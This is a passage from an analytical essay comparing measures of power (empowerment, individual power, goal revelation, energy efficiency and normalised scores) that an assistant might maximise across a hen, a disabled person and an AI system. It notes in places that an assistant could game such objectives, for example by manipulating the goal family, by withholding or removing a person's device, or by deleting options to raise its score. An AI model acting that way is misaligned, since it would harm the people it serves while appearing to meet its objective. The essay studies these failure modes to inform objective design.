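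Daubt and Redder base the horizon on the agent's own dynamics, setting it to the longest time the robot could need to stop from full speed. A similar rule would give unlike agents different windows. If the AI system's window were a fifth of the hen's, it would have four steps to her five, and the ratio would be 4 to 1 (own calculation). A modeller would then need to justify the different windows, and a stopping time has no obvious meaning for software.

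### Measured information rates

Biologists have measured how fast some organisms process information, but their figures don't replace the choice of actions, sensors and time horizon. The table compares several of these figures with an upper bound for a language model. For illustration, the bound assumes a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens (pieces of text), or 17 bits per token, and an output speed of 100 tokens per second.

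| Agent and activity | Bits per second | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a shallow chemical gradient | About 0.01 | Information reaching the cell's signalling enzymes |
| Person memorising binary digits | 4.9 | Digits correctly recalled |
| Person typing English | 10 | Text produced |
| Person speaking | 39 | Speech produced |
| Language model (own calculation) | At most 1,700 | Tokens produced |

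The bacterial figure comes from *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021). The bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of an attractive chemical by changing direction less often when the concentration is rising. The researchers measured how much information about changes in concentration reaches enzymes called kinases, near the start of the cell's signalling pathway. The cells get very little information, but they climb the gradient at about 66% of the highest speed possible with it.

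This information travels from the world into the cell, the opposite direction from the influence that empowerment measures. Mattingly and colleagues deliberately separate the two directions by removing the effect of the cell's own swimming on the signal, because that effect exists even in a cell that ignores the chemical. The effect they remove is closer to empowerment than the information they report.

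Measured information rates can also fall far below the physical limit. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) reports that a typical cell gets orders of magnitude less information than this limit, which depends on the random arrival of molecules.

The human figures are from Zheng and Meister, who put the general rate at about 10 bits per second. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published on the website of the implant company Paradromics, describes human movement as a choice from about 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible actions each second. The AI system has the same number of possible actions at every step.

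For paralysed people who communicate through a device, the rate depends on what counts as the person's own action. Jiang distinguishes the signals an implant can record, the brain states a computer can tell apart, and what the person can confirm and express. A word may be active in someone's language system while they are still deciding what to say. More electrodes could increase the first two without giving the person more choice. An objective that counted decoded brain states as actions could therefore reward an assistant for adding electrodes.

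In the running example, the better device offers 16 choices at each of five steps, which gives 20 bits in total. If it picked the wrong option one time in ten, with errors spread evenly over the other 15 options, each choice would carry 3.14 bits, for a total of 15.7 bits. If the device made no errors but the person had to confirm every choice in a separate step, five steps would allow only two confirmed choices, or about 8 bits (own calculations). The numbers are illustrative.

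None of the rates in the table is an empowerment score. The human figures are realised rates, which, unlike capacity, depend on habits. A typist makes about ten keystrokes a second. With 50 keys, that would be 56 bits per second if all sequences were equally likely (own calculation), but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. Zheng and Meister add that typists slow down sharply when typing random characters. A typist's capacity is therefore at least 10 bits per second but probably well below 56.

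Counting the vocabulary also overstates a language model's realised rate. Takahashi and Hayashi calculate that two small language models need 3.44 and 2.98 bits per token to encode a set of test text. At 3 bits per token, 100 tokens per second would carry 300 bits, not 1,700 (own calculation). But a program can output random tokens as fast as sensible ones, so its capacity could be close to the upper bound of 1,700 bits per second if it senses every token it produces. Its advantage over the typist, which is 30 to 1 on realised rates, would then be larger on capacities. The ratio would be as low as 30 to 1 only if the typist's capacity were 56 bits per second, and that capacity is probably lower.

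### Whether coarse models undercount animals

A digital agent's interface already lists its actions, because someone had to program them. To list a hen's actions, a modeller has to watch her and infer what she can do. A coarse model may therefore underestimate the hen's capacity more than the software's. This is an inference rather than a published finding, but part of it follows from the mathematics. If a model is otherwise correct, leaving out an action can't raise an agent's calculated capacity, because the maximum then covers fewer possibilities, and merging two outcomes can't raise it either.

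Missing context can also lower the score. Salge and colleagues give the general result that empowerment calculated without information about the state of the world can't exceed the average calculated state by state. Suppose a hen can peck one of two keys. The left key gives food when a lamp is red, and the right key gives food when it is green. An observer who didn't record the lamp would see each key work half the time and might calculate the hen's empowerment as zero bits, while one who recorded it would calculate 1 bit in each state (own calculation).

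Errors can also overstate empowerment. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes a simulated agent in a world that changes on a fixed schedule. A model that treats the schedule as the agent's choice assigns the agent 1 bit of empowerment, while the correct model assigns zero. An observer could make the same mistake with a hen that goes to roost whenever it gets dark.

A software interface isn't always an accurate list of actions either. A single command that accepts any text covers a huge number of actions, and many listed commands may do the same thing. So the argument holds for omissions, which are probably more common for animals, but it doesn't show that every modelling error favours software. Observing the hen for longer would help with missing actions, but only experiments that change what she does, or what happens around her, can show which of her movements are choices.

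### Empowerment per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi also propose dividing empowerment by its energy cost. They define the best efficiency an agent can achieve as

η = max I(A; O) / E[c(A)]

where A is a sequence of actions, O is what the agent senses at the end, and E[c(A)] is the expected energy cost in joules. The maximum is over ways of choosing the actions. They designed the measure to compare how efficiently physical systems turn energy into control, and they describe the results as relative to a benchmark rather than universal. Part of their motivation is that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, while modern AI uses far more energy.

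The measure could reverse the bias in the running example. The calculation assumes a five-second window and power use of 10 watts for a hen, 100 for a person, 500 for the AI system, and 600 for the same system with more compute, whatever actions they take. It leaves out the device's own power (own calculations from assumed figures).

| Agent and situation | Empowerment | Energy | Bits per joule |
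|---|---|---|---|
| Hen, released | 10 bits | 50 J | 0.20 |
| Person with a single switch | 5 bits | 500 J | 0.01 |
| Same person with a better device | 20 bits | 500 J | 0.04 |
| AI system | 200 bits | 2,500 J | 0.08 |
| Same AI system with more compute | 240 bits | 3,000 J | 0.08 |

Releasing the hen now adds 0.20 bits per joule, the device adds 0.03, and the compute adds nothing because it raises energy use in proportion. An assistant maximising the total would release the hen. The hen scores higher than the AI system as long as the system uses more than 200 watts, 20 times her power. At 50 watts, the AI system would score 0.80, four times the hen's score.

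But the measure rewards low energy use by any agent. A more efficient chip that halved the AI system's energy use would add 0.08 bits per joule without giving it any new options, a larger gain than the person gets from their device. A tiny circuit that controlled 1 bit using a millionth of a joule would score a million bits per joule, far more than everyone in the table combined. If the person also needed a 100-watt ventilator, their score with the better device would fall from 0.04 to 0.02 (own calculations).

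The result also depends on which energy counts. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend total energy for physical agents but also describe an incremental version, which counts only energy above a do-nothing baseline. If five presses of the switch took 1 joule above the person's resting use, the person would score 5 bits per joule, while an AI system that idled at 100 watts would score 0.10 bits per joule (own calculations). This would reverse the two agents' ranking under total energy.

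Measuring empowerment per joule can therefore reduce the advantage of energy-intensive AI systems, but it favors efficient agents instead of rich ones. AI systems could regain the advantage as hardware becomes more efficient.

### What to record

Takahashi and Hayashi give a checklist for reporting bits per joule, and most of it applies to empowerment scores in general. The table below is an adapted and extended version that includes the choices made in the running example.

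| Choice | What to record | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent's situation and what the model includes of its surroundings | Hen caged or released; agents do not interact |
| Actions | The full list, and the rule for treating two movements as one action | 4 for the released hen, 1,024 for the AI system |
| Outcomes | The resolution or noise, and the rule for treating two outcomes as the same | A different outcome for every sequence; no noise |
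| Sensors | The agent's own, the full state of the world, or an outside instrument | The agent's own |
| Horizon | The clock time and each agent's number of steps, and whether later actions can respond to earlier results | Same clock time; 5 steps for the hen, 20 for the AI system; sequences fixed in advance |
| Calculation | Capacity or realised rate, with the formula or estimator and its error | Exact capacity, n·log₂\|A\| |
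| Energy, if used | Which equipment counts, and whether the figure is total or incremental | Not used |

A specification should also state when these entries will be updated. A software update can add a hundred commands to an AI system's interface overnight. If the designer adds these automatically but adds a hen's new behaviours only after a new study, the ratio will drift in the AI system's favour even if both agents are gaining options equally fast.

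## Measuring attainable goals instead of influence

Empowerment counts a useless outcome as much as a useful one, however carefully a modeller lists an agent's actions and outcomes. Heitzig and Potham object that the measure has no clear link to an agent's capability to attain goals, which they consider a key part of power. Their alternative, individual power, is a logarithmic measure of how many goals an agent could attain, and how reliably. If most of the AI system's 200 bits came from outcomes that served no goal, switching to individual power would shrink the system's advantage before anyone added up the scores.

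### From goals to a score in bits

The calculation begins with a list of possible goals, called the goal family. Each goal is the set of world states in which the agent has what it wants. For example, the goal "the lamp is on" consists of every state in which the lamp is on, whatever else is happening. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, which keeps the score from falling below zero, although they drop this requirement in some of their examples. The assisting AI uses a model of how a person would act if they had each goal, so it doesn't need to know which one they actually have.

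The next step is to calculate the agent's capability C for each goal:

- C = 1 if the goal already holds
- C = 0 if the interaction has ended without it
- C = γ × (the expected value of C one step later) in all other cases

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a goal that the agent is certain to reach in n steps has C = γⁿ. In general, C is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. Individual power then combines the capabilities for all the goals:

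I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

If an agent can attain any one of k goals with certainty and delay doesn't matter, its score is log₂ k, so four goals give 2 bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) makes an unreliable goal count for less than its probability. With ζ = 2, a goal that the agent can attain only half the time counts as a quarter of a goal.

In the running example, if every outcome is a separate goal and γ is 1, individual power is n·log₂|A|, the same as empowerment, so the released hen still has 10 bits and the AI system 200. Discounting at γ = 0.99 per step with ζ = 2 hardly changes this, as the hen loses 0.15 bits and the AI system 0.58 (own calculations). The new measure can reduce the AI system's lead only if there are fewer goals than outcomes, or if the system is less reliable than the hen.

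### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions that they think a measure of power should meet. Among other things, they require C to be zero only when the goal is out of reach, and to depend only on the probabilities of its possible values one step later. These conditions leave some freedom, and they choose the simplest form, which they call a pragmatic choice. The conditions on I leave less freedom in choosing its form.

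| Condition on individual power | What follows |
|---|---|
| Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to | With the next three conditions: a sum over goals of some function of C |
| More capability for any goal means more power | |
| A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state gives more power | |
| Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | |
| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | The function curves upwards |
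| Discounting every capability equally doesn't change the ranking of states | The function is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power adds up across non-interacting parts of one person's life | The logarithm |

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, illustrates the preference for reliability with coin tosses. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than one who can only choose between two coin tosses. The two tosses have four possible outcomes in total, each with a capability of ½. With ζ = 1, both people score 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the person choosing between tosses scores log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

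The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. To pick a value, Heitzig and Potham divide all outcomes into k non-overlapping goals. A person who can bring about any of the goals for certain scores log₂ k bits. If chance selects each goal with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ)·log₂ k, which is negative. They interpret these cases as the person having all the power and nature having all of it, and they choose ζ = 2 so that the two scores are equally far from zero. They add that this value simplifies the formula linking individual power to empowerment.

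These arguments from symmetry and convenience don't establish how much unreliability should count morally. An agent that attains each goal half the time scores ζ bits less than one that always succeeds, so raising ζ from 2 to 3 lowers its score by another bit.

The first condition matters most for comparing unlike agents. It gives a hen's goal of reaching water the same importance as a goal of standing two centimetres further left. Because C can't exceed 1, no single goal can dominate the sum, but the axioms don't limit how many goals an agent can have.

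### Influence that serves no goal

For a single choice in which every outcome is its own goal, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as high as empowerment, provided the agent always picks the best action. The faulty lamp switch that works nine times in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits, for example, but gives its owner log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits of individual power (own calculation). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures more generally through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. They prove that

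B ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

Here B is a floor calculated from individual power. Realised influence is the information that flows at each step from the person's actual actions to the states that follow.

The floor comes from imagining an observer who waits to see which goal comes true and guesses that the person wanted it. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right, so the events must carry information about the goal. For N equally likely goals that don't overlap, and a score I between 0 and log₂ N, the floor is

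B = c·I + (1 − c)·log₂[(N − 2ᴵ)/(N − 1)], with c = 2ᴵ/N

When the person can attain every goal with certainty, B reaches log₂ N, the most anyone could learn about the goal. The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The last inequality holds because empowerment maximises over ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

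Someone pursuing one of N goals therefore uses at most log₂ N bits of influence, however much they have. If the AI system had 32 possible goals, it would need only 5 of its 200 bits to pursue any one of them (own calculation).

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how an assistant could give a person useless influence. In their example, the person's four possible goals are to enter each of four rooms. The assistant can either keep the person out of the rooms and let the board of seven switches work, or open the rooms and disable the switches. The switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. With the rooms open, there are 13 possible outcomes: entering one of the four rooms at one of the three steps, or never entering any. Empowerment is then only log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximises it chooses the switches.

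With the switches, the person can't attain any goal, and the observer learns nothing about what they want. With the rooms open, they can attain every goal, and goal revelation and individual power are both 2 bits. With the switches, individual power is minus infinity because the formula takes the logarithm of zero, or 0 bits if staying outside the rooms also counts as a goal (own calculation). Empowerment favours the switches whenever there are more switches than rooms, by a margin that grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

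In another example, an interface gives a person whichever of two things they want nine times in ten, and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then swap the wiring, so that a person who wants either thing can only get the other. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal in both cases, because the events still reveal what the person was trying to do. But the capabilities fall from 0.9 to zero, and the floor B from 0.531 bits to zero. The calculation assumes that the person keeps acting as before. Someone who learned the new wiring could get what they want again.

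These examples are built to separate the measures. To compare them in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome was a goal, and for each goal the person took the action most likely to achieve it. The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Individual power, calculated with ζ = 1, averaged 1.228 bits, so the floor derived from it lies below empowerment but the score itself does not.

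The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated scores would agree only 2% of the time, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement to a coin flip. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, so near misses were also common. Agreement fell in environments with more actions and outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that the design favoured agreement, because it had no useless outcomes and no swapped wiring. The simulations also did not compare agents with different equipment, so they don't show how much capacity bias the switch to individual power would remove.

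### How many options an agent can use

Individual power also takes account of mistakes. An agent with a hundred buttons has little use for them if it often presses the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that can offer a person any number k of options, each of which fulfils a different goal. The person picks the option they want with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β (beta) measures how reliably they pick the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach certainty. Putting this into the formula for individual power gives

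I = log₂ k + ζ·log₂[e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

Adding options raises the first term and lowers the second. The score is highest at

k* ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

The table applies the formula, with ζ = 2, to two agents (own calculations). The agent with β = 3 picks correctly between two options about 95% of the time, and the agent with β = 6 does so about 99.8% of the time. The table shows each agent with the number of options that is best for it and with the number that is best for the other agent. Empowerment depends only on the number of options.

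| Reliability β | Options | Chance of getting the desired option | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 (best) | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 3 | 402 | 5% | −0.1 bits | 8.7 bits |
| 6 | 19 | 96% | 4.1 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 6 | 402 (best) | 50% | 6.7 bits | 8.7 bits |

An assistant maximising empowerment would offer both agents as many options as it could, whereas one maximising individual power would stop at 19 for the less reliable agent. Heitzig and Potham say that this avoids overwhelming people, but the limit is generous, since at the number of options that maximises individual power, each agent in the table gets what it wants only about half the time. Raising ζ to 3 would cut the less reliable agent's options to about 10 and raise its success rate to roughly two in three (own calculations).

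A person's mistakes also give an assistant a reason to check what they meant. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who wants one of two tasks done and answers wrongly 10% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the assistant does best to ask for confirmation once before acting. Asking raises the person's capability for each task from 0.89 to 0.96, and their individual power from 0.67 to 0.89 bits (own calculations). Heitzig and Potham note that an assistant maximising empowerment would have no reason to ask.

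Individual power therefore discounts options that an agent can't use well, but it still gives a more competent agent a higher score. With the same 19 options, the agent with β = 6 scores 1.7 bits more than the one with β = 3, and when each has the menu that maximizes its score, the gap is 4.3 bits. The highest attainable score rises by about 1.44 bits for each additional unit of β, with no upper limit. A program that never picks the wrong command scores log₂ k bits with k commands, however large k is, so the discount disappears.

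If an assistant added up individual power, whom it favoured would depend on the kind of help it could give. Suppose both agents have 19 options. Ten more options would add 0.54 bits to the reliable agent's score and take 0.06 bits from the less reliable agent's. But decision support that raised β by one unit would add 1.02 bits for the less reliable agent and only 0.08 bits for the reliable one (own calculations). An assistant that could offer decision support would therefore help the agent that makes more mistakes.

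### Dividing goals more finely

Because every goal counts equally, the score depends on how finely the modeller divides the goals. A person who can go to bed or to the kitchen has two attainable goals and scores 1 bit. If the modeller replaces "in the kitchen" with 1,023 exact positions there, all attainable, the same person in the same situation has 1,024 goals and scores 10 bits (own calculation).

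The same choice determines whom the assistant helps in the running example. The table below assumes that each agent has a family of N non-overlapping goals and that each outcome it can reach fulfils a different goal until the goals run out. An agent's score is then its empowerment or log₂ N, whichever is lower. The entries show how much each intervention adds to the plain sum of individual power (own calculations). Heitzig and Potham don't combine people's scores with a plain sum.

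| Goals per agent | Releasing the hen | Better device for the person | More compute for the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | +10 | +5 | 0 |
| About a million (2²⁰) | +10 | +15 | 0 |
| 2²⁴⁰ | +10 | +15 | +40 |

With 32 goals, the person can attain all of them with their single switch, so the better device adds nothing and the assistant releases the hen. The assistant prefers the device once there are more than 2¹⁵ (32,768) goals, and the compute once there are more than 2²¹⁵. Individual power can therefore remove the AI system's advantage, but only if someone decides that the system has far fewer goals than outcomes.

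Overlapping goals can also give a positive score to an agent that has no choice. If the caged hen's only possible state belonged to eight goals, such as being indoors, being dry and being near other hens, she would score log₂ 8 = 3 bits (own calculation). The 2025 version of the theory avoids this by recommending that each course of events fulfil exactly one goal. The later axioms don't require goals to be separate in this way, although the argument for ζ = 2 assumes that they don't overlap.

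Choosing a goal family is easy in a small test world. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a grid world where a locked door stood between a person and the cell they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which cell that was. The designers made every open cell a possible goal, so the grid determined how finely the goals were divided. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

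In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a separately chosen goal family can distort the score or invite manipulation, because some goals may come in many more variations than others and some may be much broader. They suggest making every state of the world model a goal of its own, so that nobody has to write a list. If each state can be reached by only one path, individual power then follows from a simple recursion:

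2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ p^ζ·2^I(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p is the probability of reaching s′ when the agent tries to. The 1 stands for the current state, which the agent has already attained. Where several paths lead to the same state, the recursion in effect counts every possible continuation of events as a goal.

This removes one arbitrary choice but restores the bias in the running example. With γ = 1, releasing the hen adds 7.8 bits, the device adds 14.1 and the compute adds 40, so the assistant again chooses the compute. The caged hen now has 2.6 bits, because the model treats each time step as a new state and she "attains" all six states by waiting (own calculations).

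The result also depends on how detailed the world model is. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham rejected single-state goals as too specific for complex environments, and warned that such a family of goals would not behave well when someone refined the model. Suppose only final states count as goals, and the model adds a detail with two equally likely outcomes, such as which side up a leaf lands. If the agent can't control the detail, every goal splits into two that are each half as attainable, and with ζ = 2 the agent loses 1 bit, whereas an agent that can control it gains 1 bit. Adding ten random leaves to the model of the barnyard would lower the released hen's score from 10 bits to zero, while her empowerment would stay at 10 (own calculations). An AI system in a predictable digital environment would lose nothing. Single-state goals could therefore put animals at a greater disadvantage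 than empowerment does.

Heitzig and Potham also mention replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal, as a way for the assistant to learn from experience. These weights could also limit the effects of fine division, because splitting a goal into a thousand versions would split its weight too. But equal weights on an already finely divided family wouldn't help, because they subtract the same constant from an agent's score before and after an upgrade (own calculation). Someone would still have to judge that reaching water deserves more weight than any particular foot position.

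An assistant that could influence the goal family might also raise the score without helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising individual power can exploit the choice of goal family, but leave the problem and a proposed repair to a companion paper. They do not claim that individual power, goal revelation or empowerment is a safe objective on its own. A minimal precaution would be to set each agent's goal family in advance and prevent the assistant from changing it.

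### Goals for a hen or an AI system

Both theories define goals for humans only. Heitzig and Potham hope to extract a family of generic human goals from large language models, which would require statistics about people in general but no data about any one person. A similar family for hens might include food, water, a perch, a nest, a dust bath and the company of other hens. If a hen can reach any one of the six, she has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. If the family instead consists of all 64 combinations of having or lacking each, and she can bring about any of them, she has 6 bits (own calculations). Heitzig and Potham's condition on non-interacting parts of life uses such combinations, but doesn't settle whether a hen cares about each combination separately.

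One could try to use the hen's own discrimination to decide how finely to divide her goals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) represents a goal as a set of desired experiences, such as all the paths through a maze that reach the exit. An agent prefers whatever makes those experiences more likely, but ignores differences in likelihood below a certain threshold, and this threshold affects how finely its goals divide up the world. This would give a reason to leave out the leaves in the barnyard if they made no difference to the hen's pursuit of food or water. But an AI system with a much lower threshold could have a much more finely divided family of goals, which would give it extra bits, much as finer sensors do under empowerment.

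Many AI systems will pursue whatever objective a user gives them, so their possible goals could include every state they can describe or produce. Counting all of these would bring the score back towards 200 bits. A designer could count only the tasks that users assign, but these are the users' goals, and the users' own scores already reflect what they can attain with the system's help. If the designer concludes that the system has no goals of its own, its family of goals is empty and the formula gives no usable score. The designer would then have to leave the system out of the sum based on a judgement about who counts, not a measurement.

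Even with an agreed list of goals, someone has to predict how the agent would act if it had each one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantees apply to a real person only as far as the model of that person's behaviour is accurate. They also propose a check that uses records of actual behaviour and needs only two figures, the share of attempts in which the agent attains the goal it is pursuing and the average number of goals that each course of events fulfils. For example, with four goals, a 90% success rate and an average of one goal fulfilled per course of events, goal revelation must be at least 1.37 bits (own calculation from their formula).

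But the first of these numbers requires knowing which goal the agent was pursuing. A tester can give an AI system a goal and count its successes. With a hen, the tester has to infer the goal from her behaviour, and may mistake a failed attempt at one thing for a successful attempt at another. The tester also can't observe how she would pursue a goal that no hen has had. An AI system's capabilities will therefore usually be easier to document than a hen's, and if goals count as unattainable when there is no evidence that the agent can achieve them, the hen's score will be too low.

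## Putting each agent's empowerment on a common scale

Counting attainable goals instead of influence can still leave one agent with a score of hundreds of bits and another with only ten. A designer can deal with this by normalising the scores, that is, rescaling each one before adding them up.

Researchers can combine the empowerment of similar agents without first putting it on a common scale. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes a computer-game opponent that raises its own empowerment and lowers the player's. The opponent's objective adds raw bits using hand-set weights, by default 0.5 for its own empowerment and −0.5 for the player's. A third term, with a weight of 0.1, keeps the opponent close enough to affect the player. In the default version both characters can only move or stand still, so equally sized weights give the two empowerment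 values a similar influence. With the same weights, if the player's empowerment could vary by 8 bits and the opponent's by only 2, the opponent's choices would depend mostly on the player's empowerment.

### Dividing by a ceiling

The simplest method divides an agent's empowerment E by its ceiling C, the highest empowerment that the designer thinks the agent can reach:

normalised score = E / C

Suppose each agent's ceiling is its best score in the running example: 10 bits for the hen, 20 for the person and 240 for the AI system. The three interventions then rank in the reverse of their order under the plain sum (own calculations).

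| Intervention | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the hen | 0/10 = 0 | 10/10 = 1 | 1.00 |
| Better device for the person | 5/20 = 0.25 | 20/20 = 1 | 0.75 |
| More compute for the AI system | 200/240 = 0.83 | 240/240 = 1 | 0.17 |

Dividing an agent's empowerment by C gives that agent a weight of 1/C. One bit for the hen then counts as much as 24 bits for the AI system, so doubling the number of outcomes she can reach counts as much as multiplying the system's number by 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

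The division also cancels some of the modelling choices that changed the ratio between the hen and the AI system. If a modeller gives the hen 64 actions instead of 4, her score and her ceiling both triple, and releasing her still adds 1 to the sum. Running a system a thousand times as fast multiplies both its score and its ceiling by a thousand.

Dividing an agent's empowerment by its maximum doesn't remove the effect of resolution, because a finer resolution adds the same number of bits to both. Suppose a hen is confined to half of her 4 square metres. At a resolution of one metre, she can reach 2 of 4 outcomes, or 1 bit of a possible 2, and scores 0.50. At one centimetre, she can reach 20,000 of 40,000 outcomes, or 14.3 bits of a possible 15.3, and scores 0.93. Giving her the other half of the ground raises her score by 0.50 at the coarser resolution and 0.07 at the finer one, although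 it adds exactly one bit to the plain sum at either resolution (own calculations).

The result also depends on the ceilings. Releasing the hen ranks first only if her ceiling is below 13.3 bits. If a designer based her ceiling on a large aviary where she would have eight actions, it would be 15 bits. Releasing her into the ordinary yard would then add 0.67, and the assistant would buy the device instead (own calculations).

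Dividing by a ceiling works less well when the assistant has to choose whom to save, because the choice depends on each agent's whole score. The released hen and the unimpaired person each score 1, the AI system scores 0.83, and the person with the single switch scores 0.25. The assistant would therefore save one released hen rather than three people who each rely on a single switch, whose scores total 0.75 (own calculation). The AI system no longer dominates, but a person far below their ceiling still counts for less.

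### Whether the ceiling includes the device

The person's ceiling of 20 bits assumes that they could have the better device. A designer might instead set the ceiling at 5 bits, which is what the person's body allows with their current switch. The person then scores 5/5 = 1. If scores can't exceed 1, the better device can't raise this score, so the assistant has no reason to provide it.

Without the cap, the person would score 20/5 = 4 with the device, a gain of 3, and the device would become the most urgent of the three interventions. The same estimate of what the person can do therefore leads to the device being rated either worthless or the top priority, depending on whether the designer caps the score.

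A ceiling based on available technology avoids this but depends on what engineers have built. Before anyone invented the device, the person would have scored 1, and its invention would have lowered their score to 0.25 without changing what they could do.

### Species norms

A designer could avoid both problems by measuring each agent against what is normal for its species. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has developed this idea most fully in her capabilities approach, which grew out of Sen's work and asks what a creature has a real opportunity to do and be. In *Embracing a new philosophy that demands dignity and justice for animals* (Los Angeles Times, 2022), she writes that the approach focuses on meaningful activities and on the conditions that allow a creature to pursue them "without damage or blockage". Her book *Justice for Animals*, quoted in Chicago magazine's *Bless the Beasts*, holds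 that each sentient creature should be able to flourish in its own characteristic form of life.

The species norm can lead to different judgments about two creatures with the same abilities. The course notes *Martha Nussbaum* compare a chimpanzee and a severely disabled human who could both learn a little language. Language is a frill for the chimpanzee, because chimpanzees flourish in their own communities without it, but the human needs some access to language to live a dignified life. Similarly, under the running example's ceilings, a hen with 5 bits would score 0.50 and a person with 5 bits would score 0.25, so the person has the larger shortfall.

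This supports the 20-bit ceiling for the person with the switch. Crescenzo (2016), in a thesis that revises Nussbaum's theory, goes further and bases an individual's value on its form of life instead of its actual capacities. That would also count against saving a hen over three people with single switches, since the people's lower scores would not lower their value.

Nussbaum's norm, however, is a varied set of capabilities rather than a number of bits. OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals*, a review of the book, describes these capabilities as "significant strivings" that tend to differ by species. A hen who could choose among a thousand places to stand but could never dust-bathe might reach a 10-bit ceiling and still lack something she needs. One could give each capability its own ceiling, but someone would then have to decide how much each capability counts.

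The capabilities approach also uses the norm as a threshold that each creature is owed. A normalised sum uses it as a common unit, so one creature's gain can offset another's shortfall. An assistant could then leave one person at 0.25 because several hens would gain more in total. Nussbaum's theory gives a reason for choosing a particular ceiling, but not for adding up the resulting scores.

### A norm for something that can be extended

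An AI system has no species. Nussbaum extends her theory only to sentient creatures, so it would not cover an AI system unless someone showed that the system was sentient. A designer who counts the system anyway needs another norm, and the table lists some candidates. The 50-bit and 10,000-bit figures are illustrative, and scores can't exceed 1 (own calculations).

| Norm for the AI system | Ceiling | Score now | Gain from the compute |
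|---|---|---|---|
| What its users' tasks require | 50 bits | 1 | 0 |
| Its hardware when it was deployed | 200 bits | 1 | 0 |
| The upgrade now on offer | 240 bits | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| All the hardware in a data centre | 10,000 bits | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Any hardware that anyone could build | No known limit | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

The compute adds at most 0.17, so the assistant would choose the hen or the device under any of these norms. The norm matters much more if the assistant is deciding whether to shut the system down. Shutting it down lowers the total by as much as the death of an unimpaired person under the first two norms, but by a fiftieth as much under the data-centre norm.

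A very high ceiling also makes the system look deprived. At 200 bits out of a possible 10,000, it scores lower than the person with the single switch. This does little harm in a simple sum, since each bit adds so little, but a rule that prioritizes the lowest scores could treat the system as the neediest agent.

A low starting point could bring the bias back even with a fixed ceiling. If a developer released the AI system with only 24 of its possible 240 bits, unlocking the rest would add 0.90, more than the person gains from the device (own calculation). The developer could create this need simply by limiting the software.

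### Dividing by the number of actions

A designer could avoid estimating ceilings by dividing by something the model already contains, such as the logarithm of the agent's current number of actions:

normalised score = E / log₂|A|

In the running example E is n·log₂|A|, so this division leaves only n, the number of steps. The person scores 5/1 = 5 with the switch and 20/4 = 5 with the device, so the device adds nothing. The compute raises the AI system's score from 20 to 24 by making it faster. The caged hen's score is 0/0, which is undefined. If the designer sets it to zero, releasing her adds 5, the most of any option. If the designer leaves her out, the assistant buys the compute (own calculations).

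An imperfect device can even lower the score. The version that picks the wrong option one time in ten gives the person 15.7 bits, about three times as many as the switch. Dividing by log₂16 = 4 gives a score of 3.93, which is lower than the switch's 5 (own calculation). An assistant maximising this score would refuse to provide the device and take it away if the person already had one.

Redundant actions lower an agent's score if its empowerment is divided by the logarithm of its number of actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 do the same thing and one does something else. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because duplicate actions add no capacity. Dividing by log₂100 gives a score of 0.15, which the assistant could raise to 1 by deleting 98 of the 99 duplicates (own calculation).

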